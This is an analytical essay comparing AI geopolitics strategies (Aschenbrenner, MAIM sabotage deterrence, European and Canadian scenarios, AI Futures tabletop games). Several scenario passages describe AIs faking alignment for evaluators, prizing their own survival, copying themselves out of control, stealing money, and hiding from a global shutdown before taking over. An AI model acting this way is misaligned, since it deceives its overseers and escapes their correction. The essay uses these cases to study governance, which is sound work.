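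MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways to slow the explosion down. A government could require companies to test models before release, though such rules would need international agreement to avoid favouring countries without them. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier, because faster algorithmic progress now would use up some of the possible improvements and leave less room for a sudden jump later. *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite, holding back algorithms and letting the number of chips grow. An earlier start would also leave less time to set up the treaties and institutions that the essay wants in place beforehand, so this suggestion fits poorly with the rest of their advice.

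They also suggest that a leading power, such as the United States and its allies, build a lead long enough that it could slow down during the fastest period without losing that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued more fully for such a lead the year before.

### A government that wakes up late

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will run a national effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether people like it or not, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option.

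Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale. His model is the US response to COVID-19. In early March 2020 almost nobody in power took the virus seriously, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He also draws on the atomic bomb, which the government took longer to act on. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full effort began in December 1941.

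He expects several events to bring it about. AI revenues and share prices soar, agents start to automate software engineering, and most leading scientists come to agree that superintelligence is near. Then there is a terrifying demonstration, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. He thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies will be a major part of the final trigger. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President responds to China's theft of Agent-2 by tightening security but leaves the company in private hands.

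Aschenbrenner compares the project to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and it need not involve formal nationalization. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because even the Vice President did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

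At the time, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny, and mentioned Aschenbrenner's investment fund. The technical forecasts have since held up well. *How did Leopold do*, a check of the predictions that Claude largely carried out in March 2026, found AI's capabilities and the growth of spending on computing power broadly on track. The forecasts about government are harder to grade:

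| Prediction | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Correct on tests: by January 2025 the best models outscored such experts on hard science questions |
| AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Missed as of March 2026, though revenue has grown quickly since |
| Openly available models lag by a couple of years | No date | Wrong so far: the best were about three to six months behind in March 2026 |
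| Washington turns sombre and debates a Manhattan Project for AI | 2026–27 | Partly: the White House has intervened against particular products |
| A government-led project is under way | Late 2026–2028 | Not yet: the leading companies are still separate businesses |
| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Open: the *AI 2027* team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

A verdict can quickly go out of date. A reader of the March review put Anthropic's revenue at about $20 billion, but in its November 2026 securities filing the company reported $17 billion for the third quarter alone.

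At least one of the expected triggers has arguably happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which is close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, but no merged national project followed. He could reply that weeks of inaction also preceded the COVID-19 shutdown, and the period in which he expected the project has only just begun. But one frightening event was evidently not enough, and he never says how many would be.

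### Spending a lead on safety

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains why he wants the government to win the race and be willing to slow down. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had weapons that were twenty to thirty years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

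The same lead could give the project time for safety work. During the explosion, the project might need to stop for six months to make sure its next model is safe, or move a large share of its computing power from improving AI to aligning it. It could do so with a two-year lead and still be well ahead, but Aschenbrenner thinks that if the lead were only two months, the United States would almost certainly race at full speed out of fear of China.

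He also imagines the meeting at which officials would have to choose. Their alignment tests look ambiguous, and some want to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model weights and is starting its own intelligence explosion. The Oversight Committee faces a very similar dilemma in *AI 2027*, published ten months later, where OpenBrain would lose its whole two-month lead by slowing down.

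Three things have to hold before a government can spend its lead in this way:

- **The lead has to exist.** Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months in 2026, so the six-month delay would use up all of it.
- **It has to be secure.** Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that the companies would leak the crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security. That period has passed, and Lifland and colleagues still doubt that the leading companies can protect themselves even against AI agents.
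- **The government has to be willing to spend it.** In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a growing lead only encourages the President to keep going.

His answer to the last of these is to put a responsible government in charge. Competing companies would find it hard to slow down together, and he does not want a chief executive to control what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. The Constitution, the courts and the habits of the armed forces have long kept the military under control, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and calls this perhaps the most important open question.

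*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of developing human-level AI, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to make this less dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse are warier of centralizing development. They say a single project might cut fewer corners, but whoever controlled it would have a much better chance of seizing power.

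Aschenbrenner does not expect a treaty to provide time by pausing AI development. He argues that by the time both governments fear superintelligence, they will also see that falling a few months behind could mean permanent defeat. He thinks a pause would resemble full nuclear disarmament, where whoever secretly built a few bombs would gain a huge advantage. The superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating made no difference.

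This is a serious objection to a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, whose safeguards are meant to make cheating slow and visible but do not remove the reward for it.

He would offer China a deal later, once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept because it had no better option. MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries need to strike bargains before anyone knows who will win, because a country that has almost won can dictate the terms and can also break them. That power makes his timing attractive to Washington, but Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to act while they could still do something about the American lead.

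Aschenbrenner writes in his last footnote that countries will have a strong incentive to disable a rival's superintelligence clusters before the rival gains a permanent lead. He wants the project to defend its data centres against sabotage and outright attack. Another paper bases its strategy on this incentive to disable rivals' clusters.

### Rivals who would rather break the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will not let one another race to superintelligence unhindered. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project,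 and fear of sabotage would deter states from trying.

Six months later, Hendrycks restated the reasoning with Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also fear that it might lose control of its AI, which would threaten even its allies.

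These rivals could do something about it. A frontier data centre holds billions of dollars' worth of hardware and is hard to put underground because it gives off so much heat. The companies' security is lax, and a hostile state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. To protect itself, a country would have to spend time and money that it would otherwise use to stay competitive.

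*Superintelligence Strategy* says states should watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out research and development with full autonomy. AI that only helps human researchers does not count. By this definition, OpenAI had not started one in September 2026, since people there still set priorities and judged results.

Under MAIM, the crucial moment is when Chinese intelligence finds out what OpenBrain is doing, whereas in *AI 2027* it is when OpenBrain tells the White House. The President may learn of China's decision when a data centre stops working. He might then have to choose between backing down and retaliating before his own advisers have agreed on whether the recursion was dangerous.

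Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American Manhattan Project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to stop unless they could detect and prevent violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a way to do so.

Attacks can range from espionage and cyberattacks to missile strikes, so states would use an escalation ladder, a series of steps that each side understands in advance. A state that objected to a rival's activity would start with a mild step and warn that harsher ones could follow. The powers would also discuss what they would not tolerate, let inspectors verify what data centres were doing, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival panicked. The aim is to gain some years to replace mutual threats with verified agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage a slow recursion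 under human supervision at the end.

### Would the threat work in time?

The most important objection is that states may have too little time to respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence, which require a state to detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before the rival gets any further. A recursion might take only days or weeks, so it could be too late by the time a foreign government had noticed, checked its intelligence and chosen a response.

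Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that if it were faster, states could use their inspectors to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin. They add that a limit need not be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test exactly how destructive it would have to be.

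Their reply is awkward to combine with their answer to other critics. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could put its owner far ahead soon after it begins. Their argument therefore needs a recursion fast enough to turn a small lead into dominance but slow enough for the other side to detect it and intervene. A recursion that takes, say, six months could meet both conditions, but the range of speeds that would do so is fairly narrow. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only about three months after Agent-4.

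Heat and electricity use can show a foreign government that a data centre is large and busy, but not whether people are still directing the research inside. To learn that, the government would probably need a source within the company or inspectors with access to its records. Without either, it could miss recursive self-improvement or attack ordinary research by mistake.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise that last danger and also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so if the two outcomes are about equally bad, it might as well try.

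Hendrycks and Khoja argue in partial reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that the threat might push it towards safer methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but it does not show that explicit threats would make a mistaken attack less likely. While an escalation ladder gives a government more options short of war, it also creates more occasions to use force.

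They say the threat can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because the purpose is to stop the project rather than punish its owner. Yet they also want early attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage might delay a project, but it would be a poor way to negotiate, because an American president whose servers failed for unknown reasons would not know which government had objected or what it wanted him to stop.

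Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reviews the literature by splitting the case for MAIM into three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately, which is more useful than judging MAIM as a whole. Rivals may well fear an American superintelligence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors say, but still not dare to bomb a data centre in Texas. If they did bomb it, Washington might give up or go to war.

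In the AI Futures Project's story about Plan B, the sabotage strategy in *AI 2040*, the attacks escalate instead of ending the race, though this is one team's judgment.

### Who restrains a warned government

Aschenbrenner expects that a government that understands what is happening will race, and hopes it will then restrain itself from a position of strength. The government would use part of its own lead to slow down, so nobody else would have to agree. This is the most demanding of the three approaches for leaders at the decision point, because they have to believe that being first is a matter of national survival and then voluntarily give up part of their advantage in response to ambiguous test results.

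Hendrycks and colleagues trust the leaders much less. They assume that a government in the lead will be tempted to keep going, and they want its rivals to make that too dangerous. This restrains even a president who does not care about misalignment, as long as he fears an attack. But it can also stop a careful project, because a rival that fears American dominance has reason to sabotage a well-aligned superintelligence too.

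MacAskill and Moorhouse want most of the restraint in place before the warning comes, because by then officials will have little time and the people who expect to win will resist limits on their power. They would prefer that governments now agree on how to share the benefits, spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep access to the best AI open to many parties. They do not predict that governments will do this, and they thought few important decision-makers had yet taken in the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

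The conditions of late 2026 support the argument about sabotage better than the argument about using a lead to slow down. The American lead is short and the companies are vulnerable, so a rival could probably do real damage, while a president could gain only a few months by slowing down alone. These conditions are much weaker evidence that a rival would choose sabotage than that it could carry it out, especially against a country with nuclear weapons.

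It is also unclear whether an earlier warning would help. Aschenbrenner thinks that if a government project is coming anyway, the government should realise it a couple of years ahead, to have time to improve security and prepare its officials. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best futures involve a US government that is very alert to AI, but that the worst involve one that is almost as alert. A White House that had grasped the military value of superintelligence but not the danger of losing control of it would be a government of the second kind, as would the White House in *AI 2027* during the summer before the leak.

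## Scenarios written for European and Canadian governments

Most governments have no legal authority over a leading AI company and could not order one to stop. America's allies in *AI 2027* are in this position, and they learn very little until a newspaper publishes a leaked memo. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives such governments a larger role. A Canadian think tank has taken officials in Ottawa through a similar set of scenarios.

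The Centre wrote five scenarios with two endings each. AI progress stalls in Plateau, a few American companies dominate in Big AI, a frightening incident brings governments together in Diplomacy, the United States and China run rival state projects in Arms race, and AI systems take over their own development in Take-off.

### How the Centre built its scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. They started with 25 factors that could change a major policy decision. They dropped those that mainly act through other factors, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly result from other factors, such as job losses. That left the nine conditions on which the scenarios are based.

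About 20 outside experts commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts. The Centre chose nobody employed in the AI industry, to keep commercial interests out. But the experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and the Canadian report's two authors, so any agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers persuaded it to add an ending with a long standoff. It also rewrote one Take-off ending after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open models, whose weights anyone can download. The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

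Some of the filtering matters particularly to European readers. The team left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. European governments in these scenarios rely heavily on open models, so readers could come away with too negative a view of such models. Unless there is an international agreement, the team also ruled out any future in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and the US leads China by less than a year. Taken literally, this excludes a Chinese company with a clear lead, which Europeans might well want to consider.

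### Take-off, as Europe sees it

In the Take-off scenario, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic research at the leading American companies by mid-2026, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits overall progress to 1.5 times its former speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's actual progress in October 2026 was roughly twice its former speed, so by this measure even the Centre's fastest scenario was slightly too slow.

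In one scenario, American and Chinese officials regularly see demonstrations of what AI companies can do. European officials are less well informed, and most European leaders still think they can catch up. As relations with the United States get worse, the EU moves closer to China.

During 2027, research at the American leader, FrontierAI, and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, reaches three times its earlier pace, the Centre's threshold for automated AI research. FrontierAI also stops releasing its best model and keeps it for internal work, so Europe can no longer see how capable the most advanced AI is. The EU makes its main strategic choice in the same year. It gives up on a European champion, concentrates on adopting AI responsibly, and treats open models more leniently than closed American ones.

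A few FrontierAI employees suspect that the models behave well only because they have learned what evaluators want to see, but executives dismiss the idea. A rival company urges the US government to slow development, without success, and a whistleblower who goes public faces a smear campaign. The story includes no European response.

Europe takes notice at the end of 2027, when FrontierAI releases an open model and announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence. The White House had agreed to the release in confidential meetings because it feared that China would otherwise supply the world's AI. The model is five months out of date and reveals little about the company's latest methods. European officials begin to wonder whether open models are safe, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

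In the scenario, the American President can still bargain with FrontierAI in 2028, but European leaders have no similar deal to offer. Worried about the company's power, he asks it to offer its internal model, Pantheon, to the public, and promises government contracts and fewer legal obstacles in return. The chief executive resists until Pantheon itself persuades him to agree.

EU policymakers get advance notice once, from the Chinese side, when they are consulted before UnboundAI releases its superintelligent Sage models in early 2029. Europe's closer ties with Beijing led to the consultation, but nothing in the story suggests that it changed anything. The release goes ahead with two of the three versions open, and terrorists use one of those, stripped of its safeguards, to help make a virus. Intelligence agencies notice in time to have flights cancelled, and a lockdown contains the outbreak,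 though a few travellers die.

The only useful actions left to Europe are defensive. It leads an effort to set up a global biosecurity framework in 2028, and after the attack governments expand wastewater monitoring and vaccine production. These measures save lives but do not slow AI research.

By 2030 AIs run whole organisations and people mostly approve their recommendations. Both endings start from there:

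- In "The cognitive revolution", the AIs broadly go on serving human welfare, though not only that. Most countries pay a basic income, and by 2032 humanity chooses to slow down and discuss what future it wants.
- In "Loss of control", most of the advanced AIs had been pretending. In early 2032 drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AIs then build a joint successor, which leaves the surviving humans comfortable enclaves that they may not leave.

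These endings differ in whether the AIs were really aligned, which depended on how a handful of companies had trained them years before, not on any vote or treaty. In *AI 2027*, two committee members' votes could change the outcome, but by 2030 in *Take-off*, no decision in Washington or Brussels can. Europe might have influenced the outcome only before 2028, when it knew the least.

### Arms race and Diplomacy

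Officials decide much more in Arms race. In 2026 the American President sets up a secret project with the three leading AI companies, known to about 200 people. China soon finds out, and in 2027 it steals several recent models. The United States keeps the theft secret and, among other reprisals, bars European manufacturers of chipmaking equipment from selling tools or spare parts to China. It does this without asking or warning the EU, even though the equipment is Europe's strongest source of leverage in the AI race.

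By then, European intelligence has discovered the American project on its own. The President of the European Commission hints at it in a speech, the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders tone down their statements. Knowing about the project does not help Europe much in this scenario, because Europe depends on American AI and on what remains of American support for Ukraine.

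In July 2028 China's President publicly offers a mutual pause in military AI and ties it to his plans for Taiwan. Britain and India try to get the two sides to talk. The United States refuses, arguing that nobody could verify the deal. A month later, in one ending, China invades Taiwan and each side bombs the other's data centres. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action unless the secret AI work stops, and the American President makes concessions.

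In that second ending, the EU and several neutral countries provide the monitoring that was missing in July. They station auditors in data centres and chip factories, backed by satellite images and tamper-evident cameras. Every new crisis gives the monitors more authority. By early 2029, the EU has persuaded both powers that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what it is inspecting, and they agree on condition that they can oversee Europe's supply chain.

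The scenario comes from a Brussels think tank and gives Europe a flattering role, but it still suggests that a government without a leading AI company could prepare a trusted inspectorate. If one had existed in July 2028, Washington would have needed a different reason to refuse. It might have found another reason, as the President does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

A deal between the great powers can also leave other countries knowing less about AI. In Diplomacy, other members of the G7 hear about a breakthrough when the American President remarks that a company has built a model "smarter, I'd say, than most humans." Later, an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000. After further warnings, Washington and Beijing agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but internal development continues. In one of the two endings, safety institutes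 and universities outside the United States then lose access to the systems they are trying to make safe.

### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the workshop's background paper and discussions without attributing remarks to anyone.

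The organisers combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 futures. They picked mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect those. They doubted that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but included scenarios in which they could because some companies and policymakers are counting on that.

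| Scenario for 2030 | What it assumes | Worries that participants raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | AI little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Foreign interference through AI companies; uneven adoption |
| Precarious Precipice | AI close to human level, perhaps one breakthrough from going further | Middle powers caught between rival blocs; lost human expertise |
| Hypercompetition | Several controllable superintelligences, held by companies or by states | Cyberwar; attacks by a side that misjudges who is ahead |
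| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence, American or Chinese | A rival's nuclear strike before the gap widens; permanent rule by a few |
| Rogue ASI | A superintelligence nobody controls | Extinction or enslavement; events too fast for leaders to follow |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not formally rank the scenarios, but the last two clearly worried participants most. Those discussing a rogue superintelligence considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They concluded that the main aim had to be preventing such an AI from emerging at all. In the closing session, one participant said that the riskiest futures were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands.

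In the discussion of Chinese control, some participants called it the worst thing that could happen and regarded an American superintelligence as safer because the United States is Canada's ally. Asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI." The group that discussed American control, however, imagined a coup, a first strike by a rival, and a government that pretends to destroy its superintelligence but secretly keeps using it.

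The report's main advice is to prepare now for the possibility that human-level AI or superintelligence arrives within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would justify preparing, given what is at stake. They divide the measures into "no regrets" policies, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which might matter in only one. The no-regrets policies include whistleblower protection, incident reporting and offline archives. Among the bets are an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium and emergency plans to contain a rogue AI. The report recommends starting on both kinds at once, since superintelligence might be only a year or two away and treaties take time.

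It also says governments should prevent anyone from building human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate the risk, and citizens would have a say in how much to accept. Canada cannot impose this on American or Chinese companies. The report therefore suggests that other governments lay the groundwork for agreements the leading powers could join later, if those powers will not cooperate yet.

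Participants wanted as much warning as possible, with agreed measurements and a planned response to each threshold. This goes further than MacAskill and Moorhouse, who proposed a trigger point without specifying what to do once it was reached. But the measurements would have to come from companies under another government's jurisdiction. One suggestion was to designate some laboratories as critical infrastructure so that they could share information with security officials, but this would work only for laboratories under Canadian law.

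The workshop seems to have had little effect on Canada's main AI policy so far. The national strategy published in June 2026 covers the economy at length but does not address security or military questions, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026). In that collection, foresight specialist Balkan Devlen argues that Canada should plan for human-level AI even though it will not build any, because shaping the rules while it still can matters more for a country in that position. A separate national security strategy was still to come and might draw on the workshop.

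### Alliances, access and resilience

How much a government without a leading AI company can do depends partly on whether the leader's advantage keeps growing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) argues that it will, because once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. Middle powers could then neither compete nor make a superpower stop. They might have to ally with one and hope it respected their sovereignty after it won.

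Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers a version of this bargain. A country would commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. It would give up on building a specialised niche or pooling its resources with other middle powers. The bargain's weak point is that the guarantee might not hold. In Arms race, the United States threatens to cut off Europe's AI during a quarrel, and in one ending of Big AI, American companies begin pausing their services in the EU to fight its regulations.

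Forethought is more hopeful about keeping some leverage. Its essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises against trying to build frontier models, since catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends investing in factories, robots, batteries and chips, which become more valuable as AI improves and are mostly outside the United States. Competition should also keep AI prices down if several companies sell similar models. Both points assume that the companies keep selling, but in Take-off, FrontierAI stops offering its best model because using it for research is worth more to the company.

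Da Mota, writing for the Network for Strategic Analysis, thinks Canada's strategy wrongly equates owning hardware with having control. He wants the government to set terms for how AI enters public institutions and to preserve people's ability to check its work. A country can do both even if it trains no models.

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its models trail the best by 6 to 12 months, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*. The EU's AI Office has €46 million in funding, while Britain's AI Security Institute has £100 million. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judge in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that human-level AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The Centre for Future Generations, which helped write that study, wants the Commission President to order a preparedness report with the standing of Mario Draghi's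 2024 report on European competitiveness.

The Centre has also proposed twenty policies for Europe in *AI preparedness*, choosing ones that perform well in all five of its scenarios. With this approach, a government doesn't have to guess which scenario will happen, and it can defend the policies more easily in a budget meeting. But the approach also excludes policies that would help only in a take-off, which are the ones Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to adopt now.

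## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, the players decide what happens, unlike the officials in Ottawa, who discussed futures that the organisers had already written. An official who wants a pause therefore has to get the other players to agree to it. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these games, and the group has run more since.

### How a game works

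The standard game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and research is accelerating on both sides. The team starts there because it considers this the last period in the story for which its predictions are anywhere close to robust. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated research engineering, and that no company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that point, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, and it lets the players choose them.

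Other versions start at different dates. One played in November 2024 was set in 2026. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee. Its players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, the company's safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Some games have also had a player for Europe or America's allies.

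Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. Each player announces what their character would realistically do, given what that character knows and wants. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides whether contested actions succeed, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

This gives the facilitator a lot of power over the result. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player from an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours wished the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that it depended on whatever quick ruling the game master had time to make. The post is about The Endgame, a similar game for about 40 people, and criticises the rules for not limiting how much a player can do in one turn. The AI Futures games seem somewhat better here, since the organisers of at least one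 tracked each side's share of computing power. But a player's proposal, such as a system for inspecting Chinese data centres, still works only if the facilitator finds it plausible.

Players also know more than their characters do. The Montréal group recommends *AI 2027* as background reading, so whoever plays the President has probably read a story in which the President trusts the company for too long. That could make the player more cautious than a real president, or more inclined to repeat the plot for the sake of realism. Because the games helped shape the story and players now read it to prepare, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation of either.

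### Rolling for the AI's goals

The person playing the AI has to find out the AI's values before taking any action. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). The dozen people at the table included a President, a chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to set the AI's values, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

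The exercise uses dice because nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. The possible results include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Mixtures make the government's job harder. An AI like Adler's would behave well as long as nobody threatened to shut it down, so the President could learn little from months of good behavior about what it would do if somebody tried.

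Adler points out that the AI soon ought to be smarter than the person playing it, and that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than Adler's. The games may therefore be too easy for governments. They could also be too hard, because a facilitator can rule that an AI has persuaded a minister without anyone having to come up with words that would have worked.

### More than thirty games and no tally

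The AI Futures Project says it has run the exercise over 30 times. At 8 to 14 players a game, that is about 240 to 420 places, though some people have played more than once. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Other groups also run the game, so the full number is higher and probably unknown. Sentient Futures, for example, ran the original once without changes to learn how it worked, then wrote a new version about animal welfare called the *AGI Animals Wargame*.

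The AI Futures Project does not publish a tally of the results. It says that most games finish with superintelligence, that there are always cyberattacks, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few games have escalated to a third world war. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Kokotajlo says that the two countries quite often agree to switch off their data centres, but he gives no number. According to the description of an interview by Boeree and Kurganov (2025), *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, many of these games end with one person taking over the world.

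"Sometimes" and "quite often" could mean three games in thirty or twelve in thirty. The group could learn much more from its games if it recorded, for each one, what the President knew, when the government first acted, and what goals the dice had given the AI. Without such a record, the best evidence about government decisions comes from a handful of players who wrote about their games afterwards. People are more likely to write about a striking game than a dull one, so the games they describe are probably not typical.

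### A President with other things to do

In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz describes playing OpenAI at a conference in November 2024, where he tried to act as its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. He took the alignment team's worries seriously and gave the team more or less what it insisted on, though he thought this was generous to the real Altman. At one point the company tried to raise its alignment concerns with the President, but the woman playing the President, as Donald Trump, was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

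In *AI 2027*, the worried researchers' memo reaches Washington only through a newspaper. In this exercise, the company itself brought the warning, which should be a better channel, but the warning failed because the President's attention was elsewhere. The format may partly explain this, since one person had to run American foreign policy in half-hour turns. A real president has a National Security Council to sort messages, although its staff can also keep unwelcome ones from getting through.

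The players agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thinks it was too loose to work, and he expects that the AIs would have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well only because the dice had given the AIs something close to true morality. He thinks misaligned AIs are much more likely in such a scenario, and that the same moves would have led to disaster with them.

Mowshowitz was also struck by how much pressure everyone faced to hand decisions to the AIs. The AIs didn't need to manipulate anyone beyond appearing helpful and aligned. Each player could see that refusing alone meant losing to others who delegated, and only a collective agreement could have changed that. A government can end up handing over decisions without ever deciding to race, since each delegation looks like a sensible way to keep up.

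Most of the people who have played the game's national security roles have come from outside the field. Mowshowitz wanted more experienced people to play, and had heard that the one time something like that happened, the result was hopeful in important ways. This is a second-hand remark about a single game, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that real officials would do as badly as AI researchers playing them.

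### Unplugging everything, too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington played by well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the government players could not explain it away. The players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but they still lost.

The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it. According to the essay, they acted as though they had unlimited time to build safer systems that people could understand and control.

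The players judged that they would lose, but did not play out the defeat. When the game ended, these informed players largely agreed that the escaped superintelligence would probably find some way to expand its power, by hacking, manipulating people, or using a method none of them had thought of. Other players might have thought that an AI confined to a few scattered machines, with every large data centre shut down, would have struggled to do much.

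If the judgment is right, an openly rogue AI is strong enough evidence to unite governments but may come too late to help them. An escaped AI would also complicate a pause. Leaving some trusted AIs running might help to hunt for it, but the essay expresses doubt that governments should have to keep building and empowering stronger AIs indefinitely in case one is hiding. A government could avoid that choice by shutting AIs down before any has escaped, but the case for a shutdown would then be much less obvious.

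### Changing which government is cautious

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two games that allow a rough comparison, because each made a different government far more worried about AI and far more competent than he expects it to be in reality. In one, which resembled the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the US executive led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, while the American government, the companies, Europe and the safety community behaved as the players expected them to in real life.

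| | Cautious United States | Cautious China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pushes for a pause | The US executive | The Chinese leadership |
| What that government can expect without a deal | Probably to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover | To lose to the United States or to a misaligned AI |
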